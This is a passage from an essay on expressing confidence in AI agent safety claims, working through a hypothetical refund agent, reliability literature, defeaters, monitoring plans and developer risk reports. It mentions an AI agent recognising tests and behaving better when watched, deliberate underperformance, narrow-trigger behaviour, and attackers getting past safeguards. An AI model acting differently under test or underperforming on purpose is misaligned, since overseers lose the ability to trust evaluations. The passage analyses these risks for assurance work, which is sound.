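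Backup claims don't remove the problem in industries with much stricter targets. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a case with 80% confidence that a system has an accident less than once in 100,000 uses. It would take about 1,000 accident-free uses to support even the weaker figure of one in 10,000. Proving a stricter claim with the same 80% confidence would not reduce the risk in early use, because most of that risk comes from the 20% chance that the claim is wrong.

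### Building confidence through wider use

Starting small limits the harm if the doubt turns out to be justified. If the refund company began with 100 conversations, the worst-case average would be 5.3 unauthorised refunds, compared with 53 if it began with 1,000. If no unauthorised refunds occurred in the first 100, it could go on to 1,000 conversations with a worst-case average of 3.2.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply this idea to fleets of self-driving vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much more the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds the limit the decision maker has accepted. Each period without mishaps extends the horizon. A growing fleet covers the distance faster, so a company that doubles its fleet may need a new decision after weeks instead of months.

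The approach depends on noticing failures. Koopman and Wagner argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that launching despite acknowledged uncertainty may be tolerable if feedback from use can be relied on to reduce that uncertainty aggressively. If nobody checks the refund agent's payments, a first month without reported errors is very weak evidence that the payments were correct. The approach also suits small, reversible losses better than catastrophes, where a single early failure may be too many.

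### Defeaters and residual doubts

An assurer can seldom express all her doubts as one probability, and a single figure wouldn't tell the company what to fix. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, deals with doubts one at a time. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how a reviewer who suspects a problem attaches the doubt to a particular step in the argument. Somebody then refines the doubt into a "defeater", a specific reason why that step might fail, and investigates it. The claim counts as unsupported until the investigation is finished.

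If the developers investigate a defeater and find it correct and important, they must change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer. If it is correct but unimportant, or they can't settle it, they may accept it as a residual doubt, but they must justify doing so.

The defeaters for the refund agent would take different amounts of work to settle. Someone could check whether "the graders never check amounts" is correct in an afternoon by reading the graders' instructions. If it is, the graders have to go through the payments again. Settling "the agent pays twice when the payment system times out" requires a new test. "The agent behaves better because it recognises the test" may remain unsettled after months of work.

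Developers can accept a residual doubt only if they show that the chance of having wrongly dismissed it, combined with the worst that could follow, is below a threshold for concern. Someone must also count the accepted doubts, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Bloomfield and Rushby remark of one type of doubt that "10 might be OK, but not 100". The aim is a case in which no remaining doubt could change the decision.

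This rule requires a likelihood, but for some doubts nobody has one. Methods for calculating confidence across a whole safety case don't solve this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who made small changes to the examples in 12 such proposals and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that, with two simple methods in their own paper, deleting a piece of evidence and the part of the argument it supports raises the calculated confidence. In August 2025 they added a note saying they no longer recommend either method for general use and have developed more precise ones.

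Bloomfield and Rushby also write mainly about conventional systems, such as flight controls, which their developers understand almost completely. Nobody understands a language model that well, so an honest safety case for an AI agent will contain more doubts that its developers can't settle. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, suggests monitoring as one way to manage doubts about the conditions a system will meet after release.

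When nobody can estimate the likelihood, a company can sometimes limit the consequences instead. Suppose the refund agent has 500 conversations a day and can pay up to $100 in each. Even if it overpaid every time, the company would lose at most $50,000 a day until somebody noticed. If the company could bear that loss for a day or two, it could accept the doubt about whether the agent recognizes tests without quantifying it.

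AI developers can't cap the consequences of a biological weapon in this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create such a weapon. Acting on an unresolved doubt seems right when the worst outcome is so severe. But Bengio and colleagues also note that skilled attackers given ten attempts can still get past AI safeguards about half the time.

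### What a usable statement contains

Engineers have sometimes settled on a figure without recording how sure they were of it. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that a limit of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Weakening the claim was sensible, but it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

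A usable statement gives the claim together with the limits of the evidence. Suppose the refund company now wants a limited launch with the tested version, the filter on and long conversations going to staff. It has shown that payment timeouts don't make the agent pay twice, but it has not tried the agent on real customers. The assurer could write:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will make an unauthorised refund in fewer than one short conversation in 500. The test found two in 10,000. Allowing only for the number of cases, this gives a 95% upper bound of 0.063%, or about one in 1,600. The weaker claim leaves room for other doubts, and its size is a judgement. |
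| Conditions covered | The tested model version, system prompt and tools; the payment filter on; refunds of up to $100; short conversations of the kinds tested. |
| Conditions not covered | Long conversations; larger refunds; languages other than English; organised fraud; wrongly refusing a refund. |
| Likely direction of bias | The agent probably looks safer than it is, because real customers may be more persistent than invented ones. If it recognised the test, the effect could go either way. Nobody has measured either effect. |
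| Events that void the claim | Any change to the model, prompt, tools, refund limit or filter; long conversations reaching the agent; a kind of unauthorised refund that the graders' instructions don't cover. |
| Monitoring | Staff check 120 randomly chosen short conversations a week, including the amounts paid. Seven unauthorised refunds within 13 weeks suspend the agent. |
| Expiry | 13 weeks after launch. |

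The margin between one in 1,600 and one in 500 is roughly threefold. Its size is a judgement, and another assurer might want a tenfold margin. Stating the two figures separately lets readers see how much of the claim comes from counting and how much from judgement. One of OpenAI's forecasts was off by a factor of 21, so a threefold margin can be too small.

Missing evidence should not count as a pass. In Tan (2026), *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a computer analysis of part of an aircraft wing produced favourable stress figures, but the result did not pass because there was too little of the evidence the plan required to show that the calculation was accurate enough. Under the plan, the decision went to engineers instead. Tan's guarantees also apply only to inputs within a declared range, and the refund statement's list of conditions similarly limits where its claim applies.

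The number of weekly checks determines what the monitoring can detect. Over 13 weeks, staff would check 1,560 conversations. If the true failure rate were one in 500, they would find seven or more failures only about 4% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. If the rate were one in 100, they would find that many more than 99% of the time. If they found none, they could conclude from these checks alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate with real customers was below 0.2%. One reason for choosing 13 weeks is that the company would then have enough evidence from real use to renew the claim without relying on the original test. A shorter period might be better if the company expected its mix of customers to change sooner, for example after Christmas.

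When an event voids the claim, the old evidence may keep some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much value remains when an autonomous vehicle moves to conditions believed to be easier. With 200 clean scenarios from the new conditions and none from the old, an assessor has 84.4% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only about 89.9%, and more of them would add little. A refund company that changed its model would similarly need new tests, however long the old model's record was.

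### How developers state their limits

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview lists several doubts that a confidence interval would miss, such as deliberate underperformance and behaviour with a narrow trigger. These correspond to the refund statement's rows on conditions and bias, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But the update gives its conclusions as "moderate confidence" and a "very low" risk, and a reader can't tell how many incidents, or how serious, would show that "very low" was wrong. In the refund example, staff who found seven unauthorised refunds would know that the agent had reached its limit.

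Anthropic may have good reasons for not giving a probability. Nobody can count catastrophes in a weekly sample, and a precise figure could give a false impression of knowledge. Even without one, Anthropic could name observations that would make it withdraw its conclusion, such as a certain kind of deception appearing in ordinary use.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that recognising a test shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit records, but it gives little or no information about the direction of the bias, as cheema complained. If Anthropic doesn't know the direction, it could say so in a sentence, as the assurer does in the refund statement.
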